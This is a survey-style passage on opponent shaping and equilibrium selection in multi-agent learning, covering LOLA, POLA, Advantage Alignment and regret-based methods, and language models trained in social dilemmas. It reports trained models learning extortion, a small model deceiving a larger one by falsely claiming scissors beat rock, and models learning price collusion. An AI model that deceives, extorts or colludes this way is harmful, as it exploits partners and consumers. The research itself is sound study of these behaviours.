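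LOLA's outcome also depends on how the policy is parameterised, because the rule measures steps in parameters. Two neural networks can behave identically and still receive different updates. In *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) found that, after tuning, LOLA always learned tit-for-tat when the policy was a plain table of probabilities, but never did when they re-expressed the same table in other coordinates. Their method, POLA, penalises changes in behaviour rather than in parameters, much as some versions of PPO do, and assumes that the partner's update carries the same penalty. With recurrent networks that remember the whole game, POLA agents cooperated almost always, while LOLA agents often learned to defect. Each POLA update requires many simulated games.

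All these methods also require a lot of information about the partner. According to *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026), each requires the partner's payoffs, its learning rule, and its parameters or a fitted model of its policy. Advantage Alignment, a successor, uses estimates of the partner's values instead.

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) treats learning as part of the game. The agent plays many games in a row against a partner that updates its policy between games, and the agent's memory spans all of them. Ordinary policy gradient on the total reward then credits an action with its effect on what the partner learns. This credit needs careful weighting because, if the partner learns from B games at once, a single action changes its update by only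 about 1/B, but the change affects all B games that follow. Earlier methods of this type gave too much weight to the current game, and in the paper's tests they ended in defection.

They also found that learning-aware agents trained only with each other could not escape mutual defection, but came to cooperate with each other when the group also contained independent learners. A learning-aware agent gains by shaping how independent learners learn, which leads it out of defection. Other learning-aware agents resist being shaped, which then leads it towards fair cooperation.

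Meulemans and colleagues argue that LOLA cooperates for the same reason. Each agent models its partner, another LOLA agent, as an independent learner that starts from the partner's actual policy. If LOLA looks only a few steps ahead, this model stays close to the real partner. When the researchers had it look many steps ahead, the model matched the partner less closely, and both agents tried to exploit each other and earned little.

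### Own learning, peer learning and basin entry

The results so far don't show which part of a learning-aware update selects the better equilibrium. Shcherbinin and colleagues tested this with Meta-MAPG, a method from *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Meta-MAPG simulates L rounds of learning in which every agent updates its policy, then changes an agent's current parameters so as to raise its later return. The gradient for agent i is

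E[ G · ( ∇ log π(τ₀ | φ₀ⁱ) + Σ ∇ log π(τₗ₊₁ | φₗ₊₁ⁱ) + Σ ∇ log π(τₗ₊₁ | φₗ₊₁⁻ⁱ) ) ]

Here G is the agent's return after the last update, τₗ is the play in round l of learning, φₗⁱ and φₗ⁻ⁱ are the agent's and the other agents' parameters in that round, and the gradients are with respect to φ₀ⁱ, the agent's current parameters. The first term accounts for the agent's current actions, as in ordinary policy gradient. The own-learning term accounts for the effect of the agent's current policy on its own later policies, and the peer-learning term accounts for the effect on the other agents' later policies, which is the kind of influence LOLA added.

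At an equilibrium where every player's own gradient is zero, the own-learning term vanishes. The peer-learning term usually does not, because a change in the partner's policy would still affect the player's payoff. Shcherbinin and colleagues therefore expected it to do the work of choosing between equilibria. They trained 100 pairs in each game with each version of the update and counted the pairs that ended up cooperating:

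| Update | Stag Hunt | Iterated prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 27% | 8% |
| With own-learning term | 27% | 8% |
| With peer-learning term | 42% | 32% |
| With both (Meta-MAPG) | 42% | 37% |

The peer term accounts for the whole gain in the Stag Hunt. In the prisoner's dilemma, the difference between 32% and 37% is well within the uncertainty of 100 runs. The gain over ordinary policy gradient is clear in that game, since the 95% intervals are 28–47% and 4–15%. In the Stag Hunt the intervals overlap slightly, but the map of 441 starting points supports the result, since 72 switched from failure to cooperation and none switched the other way.

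In the Stag Hunt, the peer term can make a negative slope toward Stag positive. With the payoffs 4, 3, −5 and 1 used earlier, LOLA's one-step version of the term for hunter 1 is η · 7(7x + 2), where x is its probability of hunting stag. This is always positive, because hunter 1 always gains when its partner hunts stag, and its own stag hunting always makes Stag more attractive to its partner. At a 50–50 start, the ordinary slope is −2.5 and the peer term adds 38.5η, so the total is positive once η exceeds about 0.065. The methods that only rescaled the slope could not change its sign.

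Shcherbinin and colleagues prove that if the correction near a good equilibrium points towards it, the region of guaranteed convergence grows. They did not measure this condition directly, but in the Stag Hunt the first correction pointed close to mutual cooperation from nearly every starting point. Making the correction stronger also helped, and at the largest strength they tried, 62.8% of starting points led to cooperation.

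Because the peer term does not vanish at an equilibrium, a permanent correction can move the point where learning comes to rest by an amount proportional to the correction's strength. The players may then settle near an equilibrium rather than at one. Shcherbinin and colleagues therefore apply the correction early in training and then fade it out. After that the players follow ordinary policy gradient, and if they are already close enough to the good equilibrium, Giannou and colleagues' local convergence theorem applies.

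In the Stag Hunt, the pairs cooperated in 42.5% of 80 runs with fading and 41.25% with a constant correction, against 31.25% for ordinary policy gradient. Fading therefore did no harm, but the experiment does not show that it was needed. Fading was not tested in the prisoner's dilemma.

The gains largely disappeared with neural networks. Shcherbinin and colleagues added simplified versions of the corrections to independent PPO and trained each version with 25 random seeds. The most demanding task was a layout of Overcooked in which a counter separates the two cooks, so neither can make soup alone:

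| Version | Mean return | Best seed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 3.10 | 34.5 |
| With own-learning term | 0.06 | 0.75 |
| With peer-learning term | 4.77 | 117 |
| With both | 2.71 | 33 |
| With both, then faded out | 0.21 | 2.25 |

The median return was zero for every version. Peer learning has the highest mean only because of one seed, and without that seed its mean would be about 0.1. The faded version failed in all 25 runs. Its guarantee applies only after the agents have reached the good basin, and a warm-up of fixed length did not bring them to it. On three simpler coordination tasks the versions were indistinguishable, and in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with neural policies they all ended in mutual defection.

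### Shaping as exploitation

Player 2 starts to cooperate once the gap between a and b exceeds 0.52, even if player 1 does not always cooperate in return. Suppose player 1 cooperates with probability 5/7 after player 2 cooperates, and never after player 2 defects. The gap is then 0.71, so player 2's best response is still to cooperate in every round. Player 2 earns −1.57 per round and player 1 earns −0.71, so player 1 gains three times as much over mutual defection as player 2 does.

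Game theorists call such strategies zero-determinant extortion, and William Press and Freeman Dyson described them in 2012. An extortionate pair of strategies is not in equilibrium, because if the partner cooperated whatever happened, player 1 could get a payoff of 0 by always defecting. The pair lasts only because the partner is still learning and would stop cooperating if player 1 did that.

Learning-aware agents find these strategies without being given them. In Lu, Willi and colleagues' *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022), the shaping agent chooses a new policy for each episode and learns, by PPO or an evolutionary search, which sequence of policies brings the most reward while its partner keeps learning. Against independent learners, it discovered zero-determinant extortion. It also exploited LOLA learners, so Foerster and colleagues' finding that higher-order gradients gain nothing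 against LOLA doesn't extend to methods that search more widely. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that once an independent learner cooperated consistently, the shaper alternated between extortion and outright defection.

Two such shapers can still cooperate. Lu and colleagues first trained each agent against independent learners, then gradually replaced these with copies of the agent, and the copies reached mutual cooperation. This fits Meulemans and colleagues' result that two agents that have learned to extort independent learners become cooperative when they train against each other.

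Being shaped can help the partner or hurt it badly. LOLA's independent partner earned −1.54, less than LOLA's −1.28 but more than the −1.99 it would have earned with another independent learner. In a two-player version of Clean Up, Meulemans and colleagues' agents left most of the river cleaning to their independent partners, yet those partners earned more than they did alongside agents trained by other methods. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), however, a shaping agent earned 3.96 per step in the prisoner's dilemma and its partner 0.1. By following its own gradient, the partner did worse than if it had always defected, which would have guaranteed it at least 1, the payoff for mutual defection.

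Reciprocity gives some protection against exploitation. When POLA agents played a program that always defects, they defected too and lost almost nothing, whereas an agent that had simply learned to be generous would have lost in every round. The test used only this crude opponent, not one trained to exploit a particular learning rule.

Lee and colleagues include opponents of that kind in training. Their method, DUOS, learns the update rule itself, as a small recurrent network. After each match, the network takes the agent's observations and rewards and outputs a change to its policy, without access to the partner's parameters, rewards or learning rule. The rule is trained to maximize the agent's return over a lifetime of 100 matches. Lee and colleagues then repeatedly train an exploiter against the current rule and add it to the pool of opponents. In a tournament of four repeated matrix games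 and the Coin Game, DUOS had the highest average score, and also the highest score when agents played copies of themselves. The score against copies does not come from self-interest alone, because when DUOS trains against a copy of itself, both agents receive credit for the average of their two returns, which is the equal sharing that Peysakhovich and Lerer call prosocial.

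## Language models trained against each other in social dilemmas

Most of the agents in the repeated games above were small networks trained from scratch. A language model is first trained to predict text and then to follow instructions, so it starts the games with habits learned from human writing, many of them cooperative. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested whether models keep those habits when they train against each other, each for its own reward. The models came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and had 4 to 8 billion parameters, and all of them ended up playing greedily.

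### Multi-agent GRPO

The training method is a multi-agent form of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a policy-gradient method developed to teach language models mathematics. PPO evaluates actions against a critic's predictions, but critics have been unreliable for language models. GRPO instead samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average.

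In a long game this becomes too expensive, because the prompt in each round contains everything that happened before, so almost every round would need its own group of samples. Piche and colleagues compare whole games. They play K games with the same random seed, so that chance deals the same values in all of them, and estimate the advantage in round t of one game as

A = G − (average G in the other K − 1 games)

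where G is the agent's discounted reward from round t to the end. Every word the agent wrote in that round receives this advantage. The model plays against a copy of itself, but each side is credited only with its own reward, so this is still independent policy gradient.

### Three games

The first game is a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. The prompt never names the game and calls the moves A and B, because the models have probably read about the prisoner's dilemma, and recognising a game can make a model look more capable than it is. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, found that a model that recognised familiar games solved only 34% of two-by-two zero-sum games and 2% of five-by-five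 ones when they were presented as anonymous payoff tables.

The fixed ten rounds probably don't explain the greedy play. A known last round does leave mutual defection as the only equilibrium, but Piche and colleagues found no difference between training with fixed and with random game lengths.

In Split No-Comm, two agents divide hats, books and balls. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to each agent, and both see all the values. They claim items at the same time, and if the claims exceed the supply, the items are shared in proportion to the claims. Their combined reward is highest when each item goes to the agent that values it more.

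Trust-and-Split adds conversation and hidden information. Each agent privately receives rock, paper or scissors. There are ten coins, each worth 10 to the agent with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each agent sends one message, then both claim coins. Afterwards, both see the hands and the claims.

If both players always claim all ten coins, each gets five. The winner of the hand earns 50 and the loser 5, so each player averages 27.5 per round as the hands change. If the loser claims nothing, the winner earns 100, and the average rises to 50. The loser gives up 5 and its partner gains 50. Within a single round, though, claiming everything never earns less than claiming fewer coins.

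### The drift to greedy play

In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models started above the reward for mutual defection and drifted down to it. In the two splitting games, the Qwen models briefly earned more than the reward for greedy play and then fell to it, while the Llama and Gemma models started low and fell directly to that level. The agents learned to claim every item, even those their partner valued more. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other the truth about their hands but still claimed all the coins, so being able to talk didn't help.

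Training each agent on the sum of both rewards (the full reward sharing discussed for Monster-Hunt) fixed this only among agents trained the same way. Two such agents earned 49.9 each in Trust-and-Split, almost the maximum. Paired with greedy agents, they earned 17.5 and the greedy agents earned 50.6. An agent that read the hands correctly and always gave way to the higher hand would have earned 25, so these pairs probably also misunderstood each other's messages.

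Larger models were vulnerable too. Piche and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against a frozen copy of OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS-120B. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to gain at the larger one's expense. Sometimes it asserted that scissors beat rock, and the larger model believed it and claimed fewer coins. GPT-5 nano lost out in the same way in a single run. Both opponents are 2025 models and ran at low reasoning effort, so this is weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

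### The Advantage Alignment update

LOLA, which anticipates a partner's next update, is impractical for language models because the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of parameters. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a way to influence how a partner learns that needs less computation. They assume that the partner chooses an action more often the more that action is worth to it. An agent can then influence its partner by changing what the partner's actions lead to. When the partner does something that helps the agent, the agent should let the following rounds go well for the partner, so that the partner learns to do it again.

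In the policy gradient, this replaces agent 1's advantage in round t with

A¹ₜ + βγ · A²ₜ · Σ γ^(t−k) A¹ₖ  (summed over earlier rounds k < t)

A¹ₜ is the ordinary advantage, A²ₜ is the partner's advantage in the present round, and β sets the strength of the extra term. The sum adds up agent 1's own past advantages, with recent rounds counting most. Its product with A²ₜ favours moves that help the partner if the game has been going well for agent 1, and moves that hurt the partner if it has been going badly.

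The prisoner's dilemma above shows both cases. Suppose two untrained agents each cooperate half the time, with β = 1 and γ = 0.9. Each earns 2.25 per round on average. When agent 1 cooperates, it earns 0.75 less than that average, and its partner earns 1.75 more.

- **After mutual cooperation in round 1.** Agent 1 earned 3, an advantage of +0.75, so its past sum in round 2 is 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675. Cooperating in round 2 is credited with −0.75 + 0.9 × 1.75 × 0.675 = +0.31, and becomes more likely.
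- **After the partner defected on agent 1 in round 1.** Agent 1 earned 0, an advantage of −2.25, so the sum is −2.025. Cooperating in round 2 is credited with −0.75 − 0.9 × 1.75 × 2.025 = −3.94, and becomes much less likely.

Ordinary policy gradient would credit cooperation with −0.75 in both cases. The extra term moves agent 1 towards tit-for-tat, and Duque and colleagues' trained agents played something close to it. If β were below about 0.7, cooperation would become less likely in the first case as well.

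A large β causes a different problem. An agent that keeps doing badly can increase the term by making its partner do badly too, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. Piche and colleagues observed agents exploiting this and chose the smallest β that reliably moved training away from greedy play. With rescaled rewards, this was 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma, 1 in Split No-Comm and 2 in Trust-and-Split.

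Duque and colleagues prove that the term contributes nothing at a Nash equilibrium, so it never pushes players away from one, including mutual defection. If both players always defect, every round goes exactly as expected, so all advantages are zero and so is the term. The term therefore has to take effect while the agents' play is still mixed.

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version of the formula for more than two players. It adds up the partners' present advantages, but multiplies all of them by the same sum of the agent's own past advantages. The agent therefore treats every partner alike, regardless of which ones helped or hurt it.

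### What the term achieved, and where it failed

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B with this update on all three games. In half of the training games the opponent was an earlier copy of the agent, drawn from a stored pool. They then removed one component at a time. The table gives the average reward when the trained agents played each other.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
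|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| Without Advantage Alignment | 1.0 | 83.5 | 29.0 |
| Without earlier copies | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| Without grouping games by seed | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| *Both always greedy* | 1 | 82.5 | 27.5 |
| *Best possible* | 3 | about 128 | 50 |

Without the alignment term, the agents turned greedy in every run of every game, even with the earlier copies in place. Grouping games by seed mattered most in Trust-and-Split, where the hands and the free-form messages make rewards very noisy.

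The ablations used only three runs each. Earlier copies seem necessary in Split No-Comm, since all three runs without them turned greedy. In Trust-and-Split, the agents did as well without them, but three runs can easily miss an occasional failure.

In both splitting games, two of the eight runs of the full method ended at the greedy reward. The Trust-and-Split average over the eight runs was 41.6, but if two of them earned 27.5, the other six averaged about 46, so the overall average describes neither group well. In the failed runs, the probabilities used for the updates no longer matched those with which the model had generated its text. The language degraded, and the model often stopped following the required format. The method also failed on Olmo3 7B, which belongs to another model family. With the settings chosen for Qwen, all three Olmo runs broke down after about 400 steps and produced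 malformed output. Some of the unreliability therefore comes from the general difficulty of training language models, and separate tuning for Olmo might have helped.

The agents treated different partners differently, as reciprocity requires:

| Trust-and-Split pairing | Advantage Alignment agent | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| With itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| With an agent trained on summed rewards | 44.9 | 37.1 |
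| With a greedy agent | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Agents trained with Advantage Alignment lost a little to greedy agents and took somewhat more than an equal share from unconditional cooperators. A new model trained against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate because that earned it the most. Prompting an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the splitting games.

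During training, the update requires the other agent's advantages and hence its rewards, which two competing companies would be unlikely to share. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) has each agent estimate them by putting itself in its partner's position. The agent predicts how the partner will respond to a move, then uses its own value function, with the roles reversed, to evaluate the resulting pair of moves. Adding that value to its own gives a cooperative policy, and subtracting it gives a hostile one. The agent switches between the two according to how its partner behaves. A single such agent could teach ordinary learners to cooperate. However, the tests used small networks in two-player games where both players see everything. The role reversal would be harder with hidden hands, as in Trust-and-Split.

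### Shaping for cooperation and for exploitation

ShapeLLM, the method in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, lets one language model shape another's learning while training only on its own rewards, though its prompt states the game's payoffs. The shaper plays five consecutive 20-round episodes against a partner that updates its policy with PPO after each one. The shaper updates only after all five, using its total reward. Its prompt includes a running count of past outcomes, such as how often both cooperated, so it can follow how the partner is changing. Giving an ordinary learner a longer record of play did not have the same effect.

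Whether shaping helps the partner depends on the game:

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |

In the Stag Hunt, nine in ten ordinary pairs settled on hare, while every pair with a shaper settled on stag, the best outcome for both players. In the prisoner's dilemma, a shaper does best by defecting against a cooperator. It first cooperated enough to keep its partner cooperating, then slowly cooperated less. In Chicken, where each player wants the other to give way, the shaper stopped giving way early in training, forcing its partner to do so. Matching pennies is zero-sum, and a partner that tossed a coin would have broken even.

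Changing the shaper's reward could also make it cooperative. When mutual cooperation gave the shaper its highest payoff, its partner received 2.86 in the prisoner's dilemma instead of 1.00. Rewarding the shaper with the sum of both payoffs did not work, because in the resulting equilibrium the shaper cooperated while its partner defected. All these results come from one model with 2 billion parameters, playing two-by-two games in which each move was a single token.

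### Which partners a model trains with

Agents may learn to cooperate without a special update if their training partners are varied enough. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small sequence models that condition on the whole history of play in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against randomly generated fixed strategies. Ordinary independent policy gradient then led to cooperation, but it led to mutual defection if the researchers removed the fixed strategies or told each agent whom it was playing.

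Their explanation is that an agent facing unknown partners has to learn how its partner plays during the game and adapt. Adapting makes it open to extortion, as a slowly learning opponent is, and two agents that try to extort each other then end up cooperating, as Meulemans and colleagues had found. Weis and colleagues tested each of these steps separately and observed it. They suggest that language models could learn to cooperate the same way, since they already adapt to what is in their prompts. In Piche and colleagues' runs without the alignment term, the models became greedy even though they trained against a pool of earlier copies, but copies of one model are probably much less varied partners than random strategies.

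Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, show that a model's training partner strongly affects what it learns. They used GRPO to train small language models, mainly one with 0.6 billion parameters, to set prices for one of two competing firms. Here cooperation means that both firms keep prices high at their customers' expense. In self-play the model learned a fixed markup close to the single-round equilibrium and ignored its rival. It learned to keep prices high when trained against a rival that copied its last price, and to match price cuts when trained against one that often undercut it.

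Copies of the last two models earned 1.50 and 1.49 times the profit at the one-round equilibrium. To find out whether anything sustained the high prices, Tran and Yu duplicated a running game and forced one firm to cut its price by 10% in the duplicate. The models trained against the copying rival did not react, so the cut was profitable. Those trained against the cheating rival matched the cut and made it unprofitable, but only in four of nine training runs. Even in those runs, cuts of up to 5% were profitable, so the pairs were not at an equilibrium. Average rewards could not have revealed how the models responded to a cut or whether it was profitable. Piche and colleagues also tested their agents against greedy and learning opponents, which strengthens their claim that the agents reciprocate.

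On their own, the models never learned the most profitable answer to the cheating rival, a short price war that would have deterred it. In each run, the model tried a price war only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 replies. GRPO learns from differences between the replies in a group, so a reply that doesn't appear in the group cannot gain probability. When Tran and Yu replaced one reply in ten with a price war, the model learned to use price wars in all four runs, but in three of them it did so mostly in situations like those where they had forced one.

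### Putting equilibrium into the training objective

In other work from 2026, Nie and colleagues changed the reward, penalising a model in training for the exploitability of its answers. After training on two-by-two and three-by-three zero-sum games, the models solved 37% of larger ones on average, with wide variation between runs. Models given supervised training on correct solutions solved 61%. Nie and colleagues attribute part of the gap to badly formatted answers. Zero-sum games avoid the problem of poor equilibria, so the result is weak evidence about social dilemmas.

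Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, apply a similar idea to games with mixed interests. Their objective is

payoff − λₑ · exploitability − λ_c · collusion − λₓ · harm to others

where the λs are weights chosen for each game. They estimate exploitability as the extra payoff that a fixed set of adversarial strategies earns against the model. A score of zero therefore means only that none of those strategies gains anything. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that always defects scores very well on this term, since nobody can take advantage of it. Any push towards cooperation has to come from the other terms.

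GRPO also makes such a penalty easy to lose. If every game in a group has the same penalty P, comparing a game with the group average gives

(u − P) − (average u − P) = u − average u

and the penalty disappears. Arumugam and colleagues conclude that each game needs its own estimate. Their pseudocode nevertheless subtracts one shared penalty from every game in the group, which would cancel in the same way, so it is unclear how much the penalties contributed.

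The results varied by game and model. In a negotiation game, the average payoff of a small Gemma model rose from 6.0 to 10.9, while the adversaries' gain stayed small. In the prisoner's dilemma, the adversaries' gain against a small Qwen model fell from 5.0 to 1.25. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game, their gain against the same Qwen model reached zero partway through training but finished at 0.85, worse than before training. The main comparisons were with the original and supervised models, not with reinforcement learning on payoff alone.

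A third approach builds the equilibrium concept into the training loss. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) analyses a loss based on regret, which is how much better a model would have done by always playing the single action that was best in hindsight. In theory, models that keep regret low reach a coarse correlated equilibrium when they play each other, but the analysis covers only a one-layer network.

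*DICE* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) addresses teams of language models that share a task but can organise the work in several ways, such as dividing it up or debating it. Small changes in prompts can make a team switch between these approaches or mix them. Xie and colleagues add an entropy term for each agent and prove that only one equilibrium remains if the term is strong enough relative to the agents' influence on one another. Their fine-tuned version beat comparable methods by an average of 8.5 percentage points across reasoning and planning tasks.

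A game's only equilibrium can still be a poor one. In the Stag Hunt, a strong enough entropy bonus left only one equilibrium, a mixture in which Hare was more likely. The risk is smaller for a team whose conventions all work about equally well, because agreeing on a convention then matters more than which one the agents choose.

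## Shared harvests: choosing among correlated equilibria

Harvest, the apple-picking game from the opening section, is a social dilemma with many agents and hundreds of steps. A picked apple's chance of growing back is 0.025 per step with three or more apples nearby, 0.005 with two and 0.001 with one. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), "nearby" means within two squares. According to *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025), the usual map has seven agents, four large apple patches and two small ones.

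In a patch of five apples arranged in a plus sign, each apple is within two squares of all the others. An agent that always leaves three standing gets a new apple about every 20 steps. If it leaves only one, the next apple takes about 250 steps to grow, and if it picks all five, no more grow. A lone agent therefore does best by holding back, and Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) found in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* that a single learner did learn to harvest sustainably.

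If n agents share the patch and split the new apples equally, each can grab the last three, or wait and earn 0.05/n apples per step until another agent strips the patch. Leaving aside the end of the episode, waiting yields more apples only if the chance of another agent stripping the patch in any one step is below 0.05/(3n). That is 0.8% with two agents and 0.24% with seven. Untrained agents wander and pick whatever they touch, so the early gradient favours stripping the patch.

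### What independent learners do

Perolat and colleagues trained twelve independent agents with deep Q-learning, a value-based method, on a version with slightly different regrowth rates. At first the agents moved at random and the apples stayed plentiful. After about 900 episodes the agents picked apples efficiently and had stripped the trees bare by halfway through each episode. At the low point, they collected fewer than half as many apples as when they had acted randomly.

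The harvest later recovered because fewer agents were picking at any time, not because they learned restraint. Each agent can fire a beam that removes another from the game for 25 steps, and the agents learned to use it more and more. In a run without the beam, the final policies depleted the apples much sooner. When only one of the twelve could fire, that agent took over a territory and harvested it sustainably, while the other eleven generally exhausted the rest of the map.

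Policy gradient on individual rewards has the same problem. On the open map, Guo and colleagues found that independent PPO with individual rewards left an average of 0.9 apples standing, compared with 23.7 when all agents shared one common reward. They also had agents exchange part of their rewards, so that another agent's apple was worth half as much to an agent as one of its own. With this exchange, the return was a third lower than with a common reward on the open map, but only 8% and 15% lower on two maps with separate rooms, where agents can keep others out.

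Researchers disagree about what kind of dilemma Harvest is. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) treats it as a form of prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent does better by being greedy whatever the others do. Guo and colleagues tested groups with different numbers of greedy and restrained policies and found something closer to a Stag Hunt. On the open map, an agent did better by being greedy if some others were greedy, but better by holding back if everyone else held back. They compared only two kinds of policy, so a more sophisticated policy might still gain by exploiting restrained agents. The distinction matters for any method that claims to find a good equilibrium, because a one-shot prisoner's dilemma has none.

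### Correlated equilibrium and the game of Chicken

A larger set of equilibria gives such a method more to choose from. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. These payoffs come from Lee, Lelli and colleagues (2026), in *Phi-Actor-Critic*, with driver 1's first:

| | Driver 2: Swerve | Driver 2: Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1: Swerve** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
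| **Driver 1: Straight** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

In each of the two pure Nash equilibria, one driver swerves and the other goes straight, for a total payoff of 5. In a third equilibrium, each driver tosses a coin to decide and earns 2 on average. Both swerving would give a total of 6, but it is not an equilibrium because either driver could gain 1 by going straight.

Suppose a mediator picks one of the three cells other than the crash, each with probability 1/3, and privately tells each driver what to do. A driver told to swerve knows that the other is equally likely to swerve or go straight, so obeying earns (3 + 1)/2 = 2 on average and disobeying earns (4 + 0)/2 = 2, which is no better. A driver told to go straight earns 4 by obeying and 3 by swerving. This is a correlated equilibrium because neither driver gains by disobeying a recommendation after seeing it. In the coarse version from the opening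 section, players decide whether to obey before seeing it. Each driver earns 2.67 on average, and the total of 5.33 is the highest of any correlated equilibrium of this game. If the mediator told both to swerve more than one time in three, a driver could gain by disobeying.

### Swap regret

Players can reach such equilibria without a mediator by keeping track of their regrets. External regret compares a player's record with always playing the best single action. Swap regret, a finer measure, is the most a player could have gained by replacing each of its actions, every time it was played, with some other action. Blum and Mansour's example in *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria* is an investor who should have bought Microsoft every time they bought IBM.

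In *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2000) turned this into a learning rule called regret matching. After each round, a player works out how much more it would have earned on average if it had played a different action every time it played its latest one. It switches to that action with a probability proportional to the gain, and otherwise repeats its latest action. Two drivers who had always swerved would each find a gain of 1, so sooner or later one would go straight. If all players follow the rule, the frequencies of their joint actions converge to the set of correlated equilibria, with the history of play, which everyone has seen, taking the place of the mediator.

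In Markov games, a player's regret also depends on which states its actions lead to. *Regret Minimization and Convergence to Equilibria in General-sum Markov Games* (Erez, Lancewicki and colleagues, 2022) gives a policy-optimisation method whose swap regret per episode shrinks towards zero when every player uses it. *Near-Optimal Policy Optimization for Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (2024) uses a separate no-swap-regret learner in every state, which is impractical when the states are images of a map.

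These guarantees don't determine which equilibrium the players reach. In Chicken, the players also have no regret if the same driver always swerves. Given the payoff table of a two-player game with n actions per player, a linear program quickly finds the coarse correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff. But *Barriers to Welfare Maximization with No-Regret Learning* (Anagnostides, Kalavasis and Sandholm, 2024) proves that, if P ≠ NP, no efficient learners can always get close to the best achievable total in substantially fewer than n rounds.

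The guarantees also apply to average play over the whole of training, not to the final policies. If each player ends up acting on its own fixed policy with no shared signal, the two players' actions are independent, so the pair is in correlated equilibrium only if it is in Nash equilibrium.

### How Φ-Actor-Critic works

Φ-Actor-Critic, the method in *Phi-Actor-Critic*, aims for correlated equilibria with a high total payoff, using neural networks. During training, a central critic sees every agent's observations and actions. It has two outputs for each agent i. One is the usual action value Qᵢ, and the other is a list with one regret for each alternative action a′:

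Rᵢ(a′) = max( 0, Qᵢ(a′, others' actions) − Qᵢ(actual action, others' actions) )

An exact calculation would have to reset the game and replay it with each alternative. The critic instead predicts the values of all the alternatives at once, and a slowly updated copy of the critic supplies the training targets.

The policies then solve a constrained problem:

maximise the sum of Qᵢ over all agents, subject to Mᵢ ≤ 0.15 for every agent i

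where Mᵢ is the average length of agent i's regret list, treated as a vector. Each agent has a penalty weight that rises while its Mᵢ is above 0.15 and falls while it is below, so the pressure to reduce regret grows until the agent complies. Separately, each policy favours actions with a high accumulated regret, as in regret matching. An agent can't regret an action whose value it has never learned, so training starts with a period of heavy exploration in which the penalty is off.

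Lee, Lelli and colleagues argue that average play ends up near a correlated equilibrium, with an error that depends on the critic's error, the limit of 0.15 and the remaining randomness of the policies. They assume that the critic's error is bounded, and consider only deviations at a single decision, after which the agent returns to its policy.

### Results and their spread

The Harvest test used the open map and five runs per method. The Gini coefficient measures inequality between agents, with 0 meaning perfect equality. The "sustainability index" is the total reward multiplied by one minus the Gini coefficient.

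| Method | Total reward | Gini coefficient | Sustainability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Φ-Actor-Critic | 134.3 ± 3.5 | 0.26 ± 0.03 | 99.4 ± 2.7 |
| MAPPO | 116.6 ± 8.0 | 0.18 ± 0.03 | 95.5 ± 7.6 |
| QMIX | 94.5 ± 25.1 | 0.40 ± 0.05 | 59.3 ± 18.3 |

Φ-Actor-Critic's 15% advantage in reward over MAPPO is well outside the spread between runs, but its advantage in the index is not, since MAPPO's range contains all of Φ-Actor-Critic's. MAPPO also shared the apples more equally, so the claim that Φ-Actor-Critic is fairer does not hold in this comparison. Despite its name, the index doesn't measure whether any apples were left. Perolat and colleagues measured sustainability by how late in the episode agents collected their apples. This value drops when agents strip the map early.

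The trade-off was much starker in simple_tag, a chase game in which some agents pursue others:

| Method | Average reward | Total regret | Regret gap between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Φ-Actor-Critic | 12.6 ± 7.3 | 482 ± 21 | 54 ± 12 |
| MAPPO | 227.7 ± 13.2 | 1,085 ± 203 | 2,192 ± 655 |

MAPPO earned 18 times as much as the method that maximises total reward within a regret limit. Lee, Lelli and colleagues attribute this to one side exploiting the other, which is consistent with the large regret gap. But the regret-limited method gave up nearly all of the reward that MAPPO found, so whether it succeeded depends on how much one values the limit.

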